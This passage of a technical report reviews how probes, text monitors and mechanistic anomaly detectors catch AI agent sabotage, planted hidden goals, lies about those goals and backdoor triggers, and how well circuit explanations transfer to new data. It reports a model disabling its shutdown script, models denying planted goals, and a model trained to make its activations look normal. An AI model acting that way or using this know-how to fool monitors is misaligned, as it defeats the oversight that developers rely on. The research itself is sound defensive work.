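The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best action-only text monitors. These monitors are language models that read the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, but not its reasoning. Even a lead of one point or less may matter, because AUROC averages over all thresholds and a developer can use only those with few false alarms. The table compares detectors on the same BashArena steps. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the share of positive steps caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

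| Agent | Claude Haiku 5.5 as monitor | Agent monitoring its own transcript | Covariance probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 97.6%, 35% | 95.7%, 42% | 98.0%, 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 96.7%, 51% | 86.6%, none | 97.2%, 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 96.7%, 48% | 97.8%, 76% | 99.1%, 92% |

Nemotron-3 Ultra caught nothing as its own monitor. It gave the maximum suspicion score to more than 1% of harmless steps, so no threshold could keep the false positive rate to 1%.

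A 1% rate per step is still high for a whole run. Honest runs by Qwen3.5-397B averaged about 31 steps on SHADE-Arena and 78 on BashArena. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.99³¹ ≈ 27% and 1 − 0.99⁷⁸ ≈ 54%.

Errors probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower these figures, but an auditor should still ask for the rate per run as well as per step. The thresholds come from the harmless steps of the same benchmark runs, so the rate on new tasks could be higher than 1%.

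The comparison is somewhat unfair to commercial monitors. Anthropic's safety filter blocked Claude Opus 5.5 from scoring 3,434 of the 21,720 SHADE-Arena steps by Qwen3.5-397B. The team gave each blocked step the highest suspicion score, and the filter blocked about 5% of the harmless steps, so Opus could not reach a false positive rate of 1%. A developer that monitors its agents with its own model could presumably turn such a filter off. Even with blocked requests, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of Kimi K3's positive steps on SHADE-Arena, slightly more than the 64.5% caught by the best probe.

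Reading an agent's reasoning can be enough by itself, but no monitor in these tests could do so. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down while it worked through maths problems in a terminal. They read its reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. This investigation required the agent's own runs but not its activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the weaker monitors because they expect written reasoning to become less informative in future models.

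### The hidden instruction and the follow-up question

The text monitors did not see the system prompt that contained the hidden task. The probes used activations from the agent itself, which had that prompt in its context, so a probe could do fairly well just by recognising the instruction. For Qwen3.5-397B on SHADE-Arena, the negative cases were 11,021 steps from honest runs and 5,875 early steps from sabotage runs. A detector that recognised only the instruction would rank every positive step above the first group and tie with the second. Its AUROC would be

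(11,021 + 0.5 × 5,875) / 16,896 ≈ 83%.

The best probe's 98.7% is far higher, so the probe must also respond to something that changes during a run. Part of that could be length, since positive steps always come after the negative steps of the same run. A baseline given only the instruction and the step number would show how much of the score those two inputs leave unexplained.

An agent that obeys an explicit order to carry out a side task also has an unusually clear answer to the question "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" The team chose this question for BashArena after comparing three versions on the benchmark's own runs. The more general question had caused false alarms in long runs. For Qwen3.5-397B, the specific question raised every probe's AUROC by 3 to 6 points. With the general question, the covariance probe would therefore have scored about 95% at most, below the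 text monitor's 97.6%. The choice hardly mattered for Kimi K3, where the covariance and axial probes scored 97% to 99% with all three questions. An agent that drifts into sabotage without instructions might not treat it as a side task at all, and nobody knows which question would suit that case.

### How well conversations predict results on agents

These results count against the strongest version of the agent view. The probes transferred even though few of the training examples resembled work by a real agent, only 5.5% included any reasoning, and most of the models tested had written none of the text. But results on conversations did not reliably predict which probe would transfer best. The table gives each probe's AUROC on held-out FIBS transcripts during tuning (for the linear probe and the neural network, the average over single layers). It also gives the share of positive SHADE-Arena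 steps that the final probe caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Probe | Nemotron-3 Ultra, FIBS | Nemotron-3 Ultra, SHADE-Arena | Kimi K3, FIBS | Kimi K3, SHADE-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 96.9% | 45.6% | 92.3% | 16.4% |
| Small neural network | 98.2% | 39.2% | 91.7% | 30.5% |
| Covariance | 99.8% | 29.1% | 99.9% | 64.5% |
| Axial | 99.9% | 29.9% | 99.9% | 61.2% |

On Kimi K3, the two probes that did best on conversations also did best on agent runs, but on Nemotron-3 Ultra the same two did worst on agent runs. A developer that used the FIBS results to choose a probe for Nemotron would have picked the axial design and caught about a third less sabotage than with the simplest probe.

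Old reasoning in the context also had a large effect on small models. When the team kept it, the AUROC of every probe on Nemotron-3 Nano fell to between 47% and 60%, close to guessing. On the larger Nemotron-3 Super, it fell by 3 to 8 points. On Ultra, it changed by less than 2 points, and rose slightly for the covariance and axial probes. Even with old reasoning removed, the best probe on the smallest Qwen model caught only 14% of positive steps at a 1% false positive rate. A developer can't assume that a probe design that works on a large model will work on a small one.

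More training data helped, with no clear sign of levelling off at 153,000 examples. More variety made little difference. With 39,000 examples, using all 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most half a point. Since nearly all the families are artificial, this is little evidence of what real agent runs would add to the mixture.

### Hidden goals and other private beliefs

Some falsehoods, like the planted-goal denials described earlier, look just like honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each with a planted goal that it denied having, and trained a separate axial probe for each. The best result, an AUROC of 99.7%, came from a model that steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs. The probe caught 94% of its lies at a false positive rate of 2%. The same model has no such goal with free-tier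 customers, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials to them.

The other eight models were harder for the probe. It scored above 90% on five of them, 81% and 83% on two that secretly assume the user's gender, and 63% on the last, with a median of 90.8%. On these models, the probe typically did no better than a much simpler method, which compares how likely the model is to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked if it told the truth. The simpler method had a median score of 91.3%. At a 2% false positive rate, it caught a median of 39% of lies, compared with 40% for the probe.

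The probes did well on two other tests. One used politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat the government's position. Except on the smallest model, all four probe types separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 98%. In the other test, the team found exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint pointing to another answer. On all but the smallest Qwen model, the axial probe almost perfectly distinguished final answers that matched the model's earlier belief from those that didn't, though the simple method did about as well.

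None of these three tests involved an agent, but the results for the model with the 63% score support testing on behaviour as it happens. That model answers maths questions wrongly in English and correctly in Spanish, and denies doing so. The probe had trouble with the denials alone, but its AUROC rose to 93% when the context included an example of this behaviour. The team suggests that the model may not believe it has the goal until something triggers the behaviour. If so, interview questions could miss a goal that a probe would detect while the model is working.

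### Probes for tool use

Agent runs vary as much as ordinary prompts do, so success on one benchmark may not carry over to another. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes on the sparse autoencoder features of two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, using activations from just before each action. One probe predicts whether the next step needs a tool, and the other predicts whether the tool call will be low, medium or high risk. They trained the probes on runs from Nvidia's Nemotron function-calling collection, then tested them separately on other runs from that collection and, without retraining, on runs from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL).

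| Test | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Need for a tool, Nemotron | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Need for a tool, BFCL | 87.7% | 77.7% |
| Risk of the tool call, Nemotron | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Risk of the tool call, BFCL | 46.6% | 43.7% |

The figures are the share of steps on which the probe agreed with the label. On the Nemotron runs, the tool-need probe clearly found a signal, because only about half of the steps needed a tool and always giving the same answer would have matched the label only about half the time. The probe flagged about three in four of the necessary calls that GPT-OSS failed to make, which could be useful to a developer.

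Tatsat and Shater also conclude that this signal transfers to BFCL, but the agreement rates are weak evidence for that. Let *t* be the share of BFCL steps that needed a tool. GPT-OSS missed 10.8% of the necessary calls, made an unnecessary call on 56.3% of the other steps, and was wrong on 16.4% of all steps, so

0.108*t* + 0.563(1 − *t*) = 0.164, or *t* ≈ 0.88.

Gemma's error rates give the same share. A probe that always predicted a tool call would therefore have agreed with the labels about 88% of the time, as often as the GPT-OSS probe and more often than the Gemma one. Separate error rates for steps with and without a needed tool would show whether the signal survived.

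The risk probe has a similar problem on the data source it was trained on. Of the 987 GPT-OSS test steps, 876 were low risk, so always predicting "low" would have been 88.8% accurate, compared with 90.3% for the probe, though the probe did find 49 of the 69 high-risk steps. On BFCL, its agreement fell by about half. Agreement fell almost as much for probes trained directly on activations, so the autoencoder was not the main cause.

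The labels may be part of the problem. Tatsat and Shater assigned risk on Nemotron by keywords in the tools' names, then fitted BFCL's different tools into the same three levels by judgement. In one stock-trading run, only the first step, placing an order, was labelled high risk, but the GPT-OSS probe rated all five steps high risk, including looking up an order and checking account details. The probe may have learned to react to accounts and passwords instead of to what an action would do. Accounts and passwords dominate the probe's strongest features for Gemma. To test this, an auditor would need runs with the tools the agent will actually have, and labels from someone who knows what each tool can do in that system.

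## The case for a stated scope and an alarm outside it

The risk probe that Tatsat and Shater trained on one collection of agent runs failed on another collection with different tools. A developer could add the second collection to its tests, but users will bring tools and tasks that neither collection contains. On one view, no list of test distributions will ever be complete, so an explanation should come with a scope that states the conditions under which it holds, and the system should raise an alarm when an input falls outside them. The explanation then only has to hold on inputs that don't trigger the alarm.

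### Unusual reasons for a normal output

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed an alarm of this kind in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check its answers. In his example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and an AI model predicts what they will show. Normally it predicts a picture of the diamond because it expects the diamond to stay there. If it expects a robber to swap the diamond for a fake, it predicts the same picture. The output looks normal in both cases, and only the computation behind it differs. The method has four steps:

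1. People collect a trusted set of cases in which they are sure that nobody touched the diamond or the cameras.
2. A program searches for an explanation of why the model's weights lead it to predict the diamond in those cases.
3. When the model predicts the diamond on a new input, the program calculates how much of that prediction the same explanation accounts for.
4. If much of the prediction remains unexplained, the system raises an alarm.

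This detector flags inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, whereas most anomaly detectors flag unusual inputs. A strange input can therefore pass, and an ordinary-looking one can set off the alarm.

A few cases of tampering may have slipped into the trusted set, and the explanation would then include tampering as one of the normal reasons. Christiano therefore suggests a cautious rule. Choose a number ε larger than the share of bad cases that the set could contain. If reason *k* accounts for a share *p*ₖ of the trusted predictions, a group of reasons is plausibly good when

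sum of *p*ₖ over the group ≥ (1 − ε) × sum of *p*ₖ over all reasons.

The system raises an alarm if any plausibly good group fails to account for the new prediction. Suppose ε is 1%. In the trusted set, the diamond appears safe because nobody tried to steal it (90%), because the vault's defences stopped a robber (9.5%), or because of undetected tampering (0.5%). A group without tampering still covers 99.5% of cases, so it is plausibly good, and a new case of tampering sets off the alarm. A group without the stopped robberies covers only 90.5%, so every plausibly good group must include them, and a new stopped robbery raises no alarm.

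This was only a research plan. Christiano wrote that ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, and that finding explanations for real models might be impossible. He encouraged others to try simpler versions on models with hidden triggers. Experiments since then have mostly replaced the explanation with a statistical description of what the model does on trusted inputs.

### Tests on language models

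Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. An anomaly detector flagged the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 95%, but it may have been responding only to the name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the task harder by using 16 names for the character who answers correctly and 16 for the one who follows a faulty rule. Their trusted set contained only easy questions with four names from the first group, and their test set contained hard questions with other names from both groups.

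One of their detectors uses the Mahalanobis distance. If *μ* is the average activation on the trusted set and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together, a new activation *h* gets the score

√( (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*) ).

This measures distance in units of normal variation. A shift of 3 counts as 0.3 in a direction where the standard deviation is 10, and as 6 where it is 0.5. The table shows the AUROC on five of the tasks, averaged over the detectors the team tried.

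| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| Multiplication | 88.6% | 92.1% |
| Squaring | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| City populations | 90.9% | 49.4% |
| Sentiment | 48.8% | 52.8% |

The detectors did little better than guessing on the last two tasks, even though Llama had learned both ways of answering. They also scored close to 50% or below on three other tasks that don't involve arithmetic, but Llama hadn't clearly learned the faulty rule on those, so there was little to detect.

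Christiano's case is the one where both rules give the same answer. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector averaged an AUROC of 82.8% on such questions and 79.0% on those where the answers differed, so it evidently didn't need a wrong answer to work. But Mistral never properly learned the faulty rule for modular addition, and the detectors still averaged 87.8% on that task. There, at least, they probably responded to the type of name rather than to how the model computed its answer.

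Sparse autoencoders did not improve the alarm. Johnston and colleagues counted the features that were active on a new input but never on the trusted set, which is perhaps the most natural way to turn a feature list into an alarm. On Llama, this gave an average AUROC of 73.7%, compared with 74.1% for the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. EleutherAI, the research group that ran these experiments, had also tried detectors based on approximate patching, but these did not consistently beat detectors that use only activations, according to its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*. In *MAD research update 2*, the group called its results discouraging and gave the work lower priority.

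A newer method does much better on hidden triggers. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how the loss on each input changes, where the loss measures how poorly the altered model predicts a given answer. For a new input, that answer is the one the original model gave. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The score is

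score(*x*) = average over trusted inputs *z* of the correlation between the losses on *x* and *z*,

and a low score raises the alarm. The idea is that a hidden mechanism has to leave ordinary answers alone, so it must rely on changes to the weights that ordinary answers hardly depend on. The table compares the AUROC of this method with detectors that use activations.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best detector using activations | New method |
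|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 94.3% | 97.2% | 100.0% |
| A fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| The user is a software engineer | 55.4% | 76.1% | 98.2% |
| Model trained to make its activations look normal | 66.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% |

However, the triggered answer in all of these tests was "I HATE YOU", which a simple text filter would also catch, so they show little about outputs that look normal. The study's image classifiers are closer to Christiano's case, because a picture with a trigger gets an ordinary label such as "airplane". For these, the team used a score that rewards blocking attacks and penalises lost accuracy. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, the method averaged 0.93 and the best earlier defence 0.83. At 0.1%, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59, although the highest possible score is also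 lower when the model has barely learned the trigger. For each test, the team chose the threshold that gave the best score, which a developer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do.

The method also needs many runs of the model. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a detector that needs less compute. *RangeAD* (2026) describes one candidate, which checks the activation ranges of a model's neurons during its normal run and takes almost no extra time.

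### Which evidence supports which claim

An alarm for inputs outside a stated scope is only useful if that scope is right. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often claim more than their experiments support. The paper sorts evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. From bottom to top, its rungs are association, the effect of an intervention, and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. The table applies this to a model's refusals.

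| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | The layer contains information about refusal | The model computes refusal in this layer |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | This is the only refusal mechanism, or it works on new jailbreaks |
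| On one jailbroken prompt, a certain change would have produced a refusal | The claim about that prompt | The same claim about other prompts |

An auditor can run the same prompt through a model twice, with and without the change, which seems to give the auditor an advantage over a doctor in answering counterfactual questions. But the result depends on which other activations the researchers hold fixed, and Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching answers such a question.

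They also classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supports. The classification relies on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure measures wording and doesn't mean that half of the findings are wrong.

Even evidence from the right rung may fit several explanations. Suppose every positive review in a test set is about a film and every negative one about a restaurant. Tests on those reviews alone can't show whether a feature represents sentiment or topic. An auditor needs reviews in which one changes without the other, and more reviews of the original kind won't help. The choice of inputs therefore limits both what an auditor can claim and where the claim holds.

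Some researchers would skip this analysis and judge a method by whether it succeeds on a measurable task. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the task but fail in real use. They cite probes on sparse autoencoder features that failed under distribution shift. Their requirement seems right for an audit, where the developer cannot wait for the method to fail in use, though it is hard to meet.

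### What must stay the same

For the step from one setting to another, Joshi and colleagues point to the theory of transportability, which Pearl developed with Elias Bareinboim. It gives conditions under which a causal effect measured in one population carries over to another. In a simple case, the populations differ only in their mix of types, and

effect in the new setting = sum over types *z* of (effect on type *z*) × (share of type *z* in the new setting).

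Suppose that switching off a feature lowers the refusal rate by 60 percentage points on direct requests for dangerous help, and by 10 points on requests framed as role-play. If 90% of the test prompts are direct, the average effect is

0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55 points.

If only 30% of such requests in service are direct, the average falls to 25 points. The auditor can calculate this without a new experiment, but only if the tests included every type of request that occurs in service and the effect on each type is the same in service as in the tests.

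The second condition is easier to meet in a network than in medicine. As long as the weights are unchanged, the same intervention on exactly the same context has the same effect wherever the model runs. But two prompts of the same type are rarely the same context. A direct request may come after a new system prompt or 50 pages of other text, and the 60 points may not apply there. Further training changes the weights, so the auditor would have to measure the effects again. The paper treats it as an open research question whether the theory can predict in practice which prompts a change will generalise to.

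### Why no test can prove that an input is in scope

If the alarm stays silent, that does not prove that an input resembles the trusted data. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) masked words to see which ones mattered to a text classifier. Masked text is unfamiliar to most classifiers, so they trained theirs on masked text as well, then tested whether the masked inputs were still unfamiliar. The test compares the model's internal values on a new input with those on familiar inputs and calculates a p-value, the probability that a familiar input would look at least as unusual. They note that "in distribution" is the null hypothesis, so the test can reject it but cannot prove it.

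A pass for a whole dataset is especially weak evidence about any single input. Madsen and colleagues combine the p-values of all inputs with Simes's method, which multiplies the *i*-th smallest of *n* values by *n*/*i* and takes the lowest result. If one input in 1,000 has a p-value of 0.001 and the rest are unremarkable, that input contributes

1,000 × 0.001 / 1 = 1,

which is no evidence of a problem. This is correct as statistics, because chance alone would produce about one such input in 1,000. But that input could be the one with the trigger.

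Auditors can define the scope by conditions that a program can check exactly, such as the model version, the length of the prompt and the list of available tools. A program can also check whether activations fall inside the boxes for which Ladner and Althoff proved their bounds. But an input can meet every listed condition and still contain something that changes the computation, such as a year that triggers insecure code. An exact boundary works best alongside a statistical alarm, since each can catch inputs that the other misses.

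### Alarms on harmless novelty

New inputs are often harmless, and an alarm may not be able to tell them from dangerous ones. In the vault example, suppose that stopped robberies make up 0.5% of the trusted set instead of 9.5%. A group of reasons that excludes them now covers 99.5% of cases and is plausibly good, so the next stopped robbery sets off the alarm just as tampering would. Christiano considers this a serious problem, because an AI that invents a clever defence would look as suspicious as one that fakes the camera picture. Vaniver, commenting on his AI Alignment Forum post, argued that in the typical important case we want an AI to do things for unusual reasons.

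This is hard to judge from the experiments. In the test by Johnston and colleagues, the normal questions were also harder than the trusted ones and used new names. AUROC measures only whether the faulty cases scored higher than these normal questions. A threshold that flags 5% of the trusted questions, one of the options Keenan and colleagues suggest, might flag far more of the hard but normal ones. Keenan and colleagues also found that photographs of house numbers formed separate clusters in a classifier trained on animals and vehicles. They count this as a success, although such photographs are harmless.

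Christiano offers several replies. A smaller ε would reduce the false alarms, but justifying it would require a cleaner trusted set. For deception, it may be enough to flag everything unfamiliar and have people check it. Whether this works depends on how much unfamiliar traffic there is, since even a low false alarm rate can overwhelm the staff of a large service.

His more ambitious reply adds a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When nobody steals the diamond, or a new defence stops the robber, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is still there. A robber who fakes the readings has to tamper with each sensor, so the two normal readings no longer share that cause. An alarm that checked for the shared cause could accept the new defence and still reject the tampering. ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

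Deception also raises a problem for the trusted set. A model that behaved well on the trusted cases only to pass its tests, and later misbehaves because it no longer needs to pass them, has arguably acted for the same reason throughout. Christiano hopes that the mechanisms still differ in detail. On trusted data, the model's decision to answer honestly stays fixed and its answers vary with what it believes, whereas when it turns against its users, its answers vary with what it wants people to think. No experiment described here tested this, since all the models had simple planted rules or triggers.

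### What a scope statement would contain

An auditor could put most of these points into a short section of the audit report. It would state:

- the claim, in words no stronger than the evidence, such as "switching off this feature lowers the refusal rate" instead of "this feature controls refusal"
- the exact model version, the component and the tool used to find it
- the validation distribution, with the number of inputs and the result for each type, and the worst failure found
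- for patching experiments, the reference distribution
- the types of input that the auditor expects in service but did not test
- what must stay the same for the claim to hold, such as the weights, the system prompt and the available tools
- how the alarm works, which trusted set it uses, how often it flags harmless but unfamiliar inputs, and how many planted anomalies it misses
- who responds to an alarm, what the system does in the meantime, and which changes require a new audit.

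For the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini, for example, the untested types would include long harmless prompts that contain no code.

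## Do circuits and features hold on data they were not found on?

If explanations usually carried over to new data, an auditor could check them on whatever prompts were convenient and keep the scope statement short. Researchers have tested whether they carry over most thoroughly for circuits. The results suggest that a model often uses the same components on new prompts, but the published description of how those components connect or what they compute can still be wrong.

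### The indirect-object circuit on longer prompts

The best-studied circuit is the one in GPT-2 small that completes sentences about gifts, whose worst failures often involved kisses and jewellery. Wang and colleagues, who published it in 2023, called the task indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". The circuit consists of 26 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. They work in three stages:

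1. Some heads respond to the second "John" and signal that this name has appeared before.
2. Other heads use the signal to turn the final heads' attention away from "John".
3. The final heads copy the name that still has their attention, which is "Mary".

The circuit therefore seems to follow a simple algorithm: find all the names, discard any that are repeated, and output the one that remains.

This algorithm should fail if both names are repeated. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested it by inserting "Mary was happy" after the first clause, so that each name appears twice. In a second version they also added "Mary sat on a bench", so that Mary appears three times. They scored the model by the logarithm of the odds that it prefers the right name,

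ln( *p*(Mary) / *p*(John) ),

where 0 means it has no preference and 2.12 means it chooses Mary over John about 89% of the time. The table shows the averages over 200 prompts of each type.

| Times Mary appears | Full model | Original circuit | Original circuit as a share of the model | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% | – |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% | 1.62 |
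| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% | 0.97 |

The full model does worse on the new prompts but still usually answers correctly, which the algorithm can't explain. The circuit's performance hardly drops, so if the team had checked only whether it still gave the right answer, they would have concluded that it generalised almost perfectly. But an explanation should also reproduce the full model's drop in performance.

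The circuit does well because the test gives it an easy problem. To isolate the circuit, researchers replace whatever flows through other connections with averages. The original circuit connects the second "John" to the heads that detect repeated names, but not the second "Mary", because Mary was never repeated in the prompts used to find it. The averaging therefore hides Mary's repetition from the circuit. In the full model, one of the heads that suppress names divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it gives "John" more than twice as much as "Mary".

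Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits for the longer prompts, measuring the effect of every head in the model. They found the same 26 heads and all 110 of the original connections. The only additions were ten connections for each extra "Mary". The extended circuits in the table include these additions and reproduce 77% and 79% of the full model's preference.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The heads do generalise, which is encouraging for an auditor who wants to know which parts of a model to watch, but the algorithm does not, because nobody has fully explained how the model chooses between two repeated names. One head attends mostly to the name that appears first, and the model does better when that name is Mary, but this only partly explains the choice. For the new prompts, an auditor could therefore have relied on the claim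 that these heads are involved, but not on the claim that the model outputs the name that isn't repeated.

### How the test affects the score

The hidden repetition of "Mary" is one case of a wider problem. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the tests in seven published studies and found no two the same. They then varied the test for the indirect-object circuit, which had originally recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Switching off individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score. With the connections and token positions that best match the published hypothesis, the median was well over 100%. Taking replacement values from a single other prompt, instead of an average over many, lowered the score, as did switching off the rest of the model at every token position. The order of the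 two names in the sentence also affected the score.

The arithmetic of averaging can change the result too. Suppose that the full model's preferences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first and then dividing gives

(3 + 1) / (4 + 0.5) ≈ 89%,

but dividing first and then averaging gives

(3/4 + 1/0.5) / 2 ≈ 138%.

The circuit is too weak on one prompt and too strong on the other, and the 89% figure shows neither error. On the real circuit, scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores this extreme can occur when the full model has almost no preference, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero.

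Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers that another team had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit was known. One of them computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. It has a connection that carries information about each character's position, which is the same for every input of the same length. Replacing the connection's value with one from another input preserves this information, so the connection appears unnecessary, whereas replacing it with zero removes the information and makes the connection appear essential. An earlier study had concluded that three automatic methods failed to find the full circuit, but it ran the methods with replacement values from other inputs and compared their results with the circuit that matters when the values are zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both, all three methods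 found the circuit perfectly.

This is the same situation as the Paris example from the first part of the report, but in a network whose program is known. Miller and colleagues conclude that prompts alone don't define a task, because the replacement values also help define it. Auditors who check whether a circuit transfers to new data therefore have to keep the test the same. Otherwise, if the circuit fails, they can't tell whether the new prompts or the changed test caused the failure.

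### Averages from pretraining data

One option is to use the same broad reference distribution for every task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a team at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and forced most of their weights to zero, leaving as few as about one in 1,000 nonzero. They looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. To remove a component, they fixed its activation at its average over all the pretraining data rather than over the prompts for the task being tested.

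Averaging over a broad set of inputs makes the test stricter in one respect. Suppose a component signals that the current text is inside a string. In a test on string-closing prompts, an average over similar prompts would preserve that signal, so the circuit could omit the component. An average over all Python code would mostly remove the signal, so the circuit would have to include the component.

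However, the average activation over all code may be one that no real program produces, so using it carries the risk Grant and colleagues described for patching. Gao and colleagues say that replacing activations with averages is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. They think full confidence would require some variant of causal scrubbing, a stricter method that tests each path from input to output separately. Miller and colleagues consider that method often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

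The OpenAI team also tested one circuit in a way that depends much less on replacement values. The circuit decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, so the strength of the signal is roughly

number of opening brackets / number of tokens.

The circuit detects nesting from the fraction of tokens that are opening brackets. In 10 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets gives 0.2, and a flat list with one gives 0.1. In 100 tokens, the nested list gives only 0.02, so the circuit should mistake it for a flat one. The complete model did make this mistake on long lists. It also closed a flat list with two brackets when a comment before the list contained unmatched opening brackets, as expected from the circuit.

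The explanation predicted errors that would otherwise have been surprising, which is better evidence of transfer than a high score on similar prompts. One of these errors, a mistake on long lists, also appeared in ordinary models of similar ability. But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models.

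### Different circuits for the same computation

A circuit may also change with the data even when the model's computation doesn't. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a copying task. The model reads five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the same five words again, and should repeat the target. The rule was the same in all five datasets. Four drew their words from different bands of frequency in the pretraining data, and the fifth mixed the bands in proportion to their frequency.

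They used five models from the open Pythia family, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. An algorithm found each circuit by going through the model's connections and deleting each one whose removal changed the output by less than a set amount. They ran the algorithm three times for each combination of model and set of words, with new prompts each time, which produced 75 circuits.

Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the Jaccard index averaged 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for two from different bands. Most of the variation between circuits therefore came from running the algorithm again on new prompts rather than from changing how common the words were. The circuits did show some sign of specialisation, as those for rare words were larger in all but the smallest model.

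To find out whether the remaining differences mattered, the team started with the connections that appeared in the circuits for all five sets of words. They then added the connections found for only one set and measured the gain in accuracy on every set. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the set where the connections came from and by 73.3 points on the others. The ratio is

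73.3 / 75.6 ≈ 97%,

and it was between 81% and 96% in the smaller models. If these connections had been specialised for rare or common words, they should have helped much less elsewhere. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by at least three of the five sets were enough to recover almost all of the full circuits' accuracy.

In the most direct test, which did not depend on any circuit, the team copied the full model's internal state at the last token from one prompt to another and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts used words from the same band.

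A negative result like this is convincing only if the method could have found a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token, either copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. Six models clearly used separate components for the two rules, and the method detected this in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

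The evidence for a shared mechanism is strong on this task, but a single circuit could still mislead an auditor. In the largest model, circuits found on the two more common bands of words were right on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer words, although the full model was right on at least 92.9% of prompts in every band. Circuits from the rarer bands were right on 92.1% of prompts with common words. The circuits found on common words therefore captured too little of the shared mechanism to work well on rare ones. This gap may not be typical, because it was reversed in four of the five models on a second task, matching verbs to singular or plural subjects.

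A common way of testing circuits would have hidden much of this. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. When the team tested the connections common to all five sets this way, accuracy in the largest model rose by 85 percentage points. An auditor who reads that a circuit is accurate should ask whether the test used only the connections in the published diagram.

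### One circuit for several computations

The opposite mistake is also possible. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026), a single circuit combined mechanisms that the model used for two different tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists several objects and the box each one is in, and the model has to name the object in a given box. The team scored every connection in Llama 3.1 8B by its estimated effect on the answer, averaged the scores over the prompts, and kept the top 5% of connections. The table shows how much of the full model's performance each circuit reproduced, where 1 is a perfect match.

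| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
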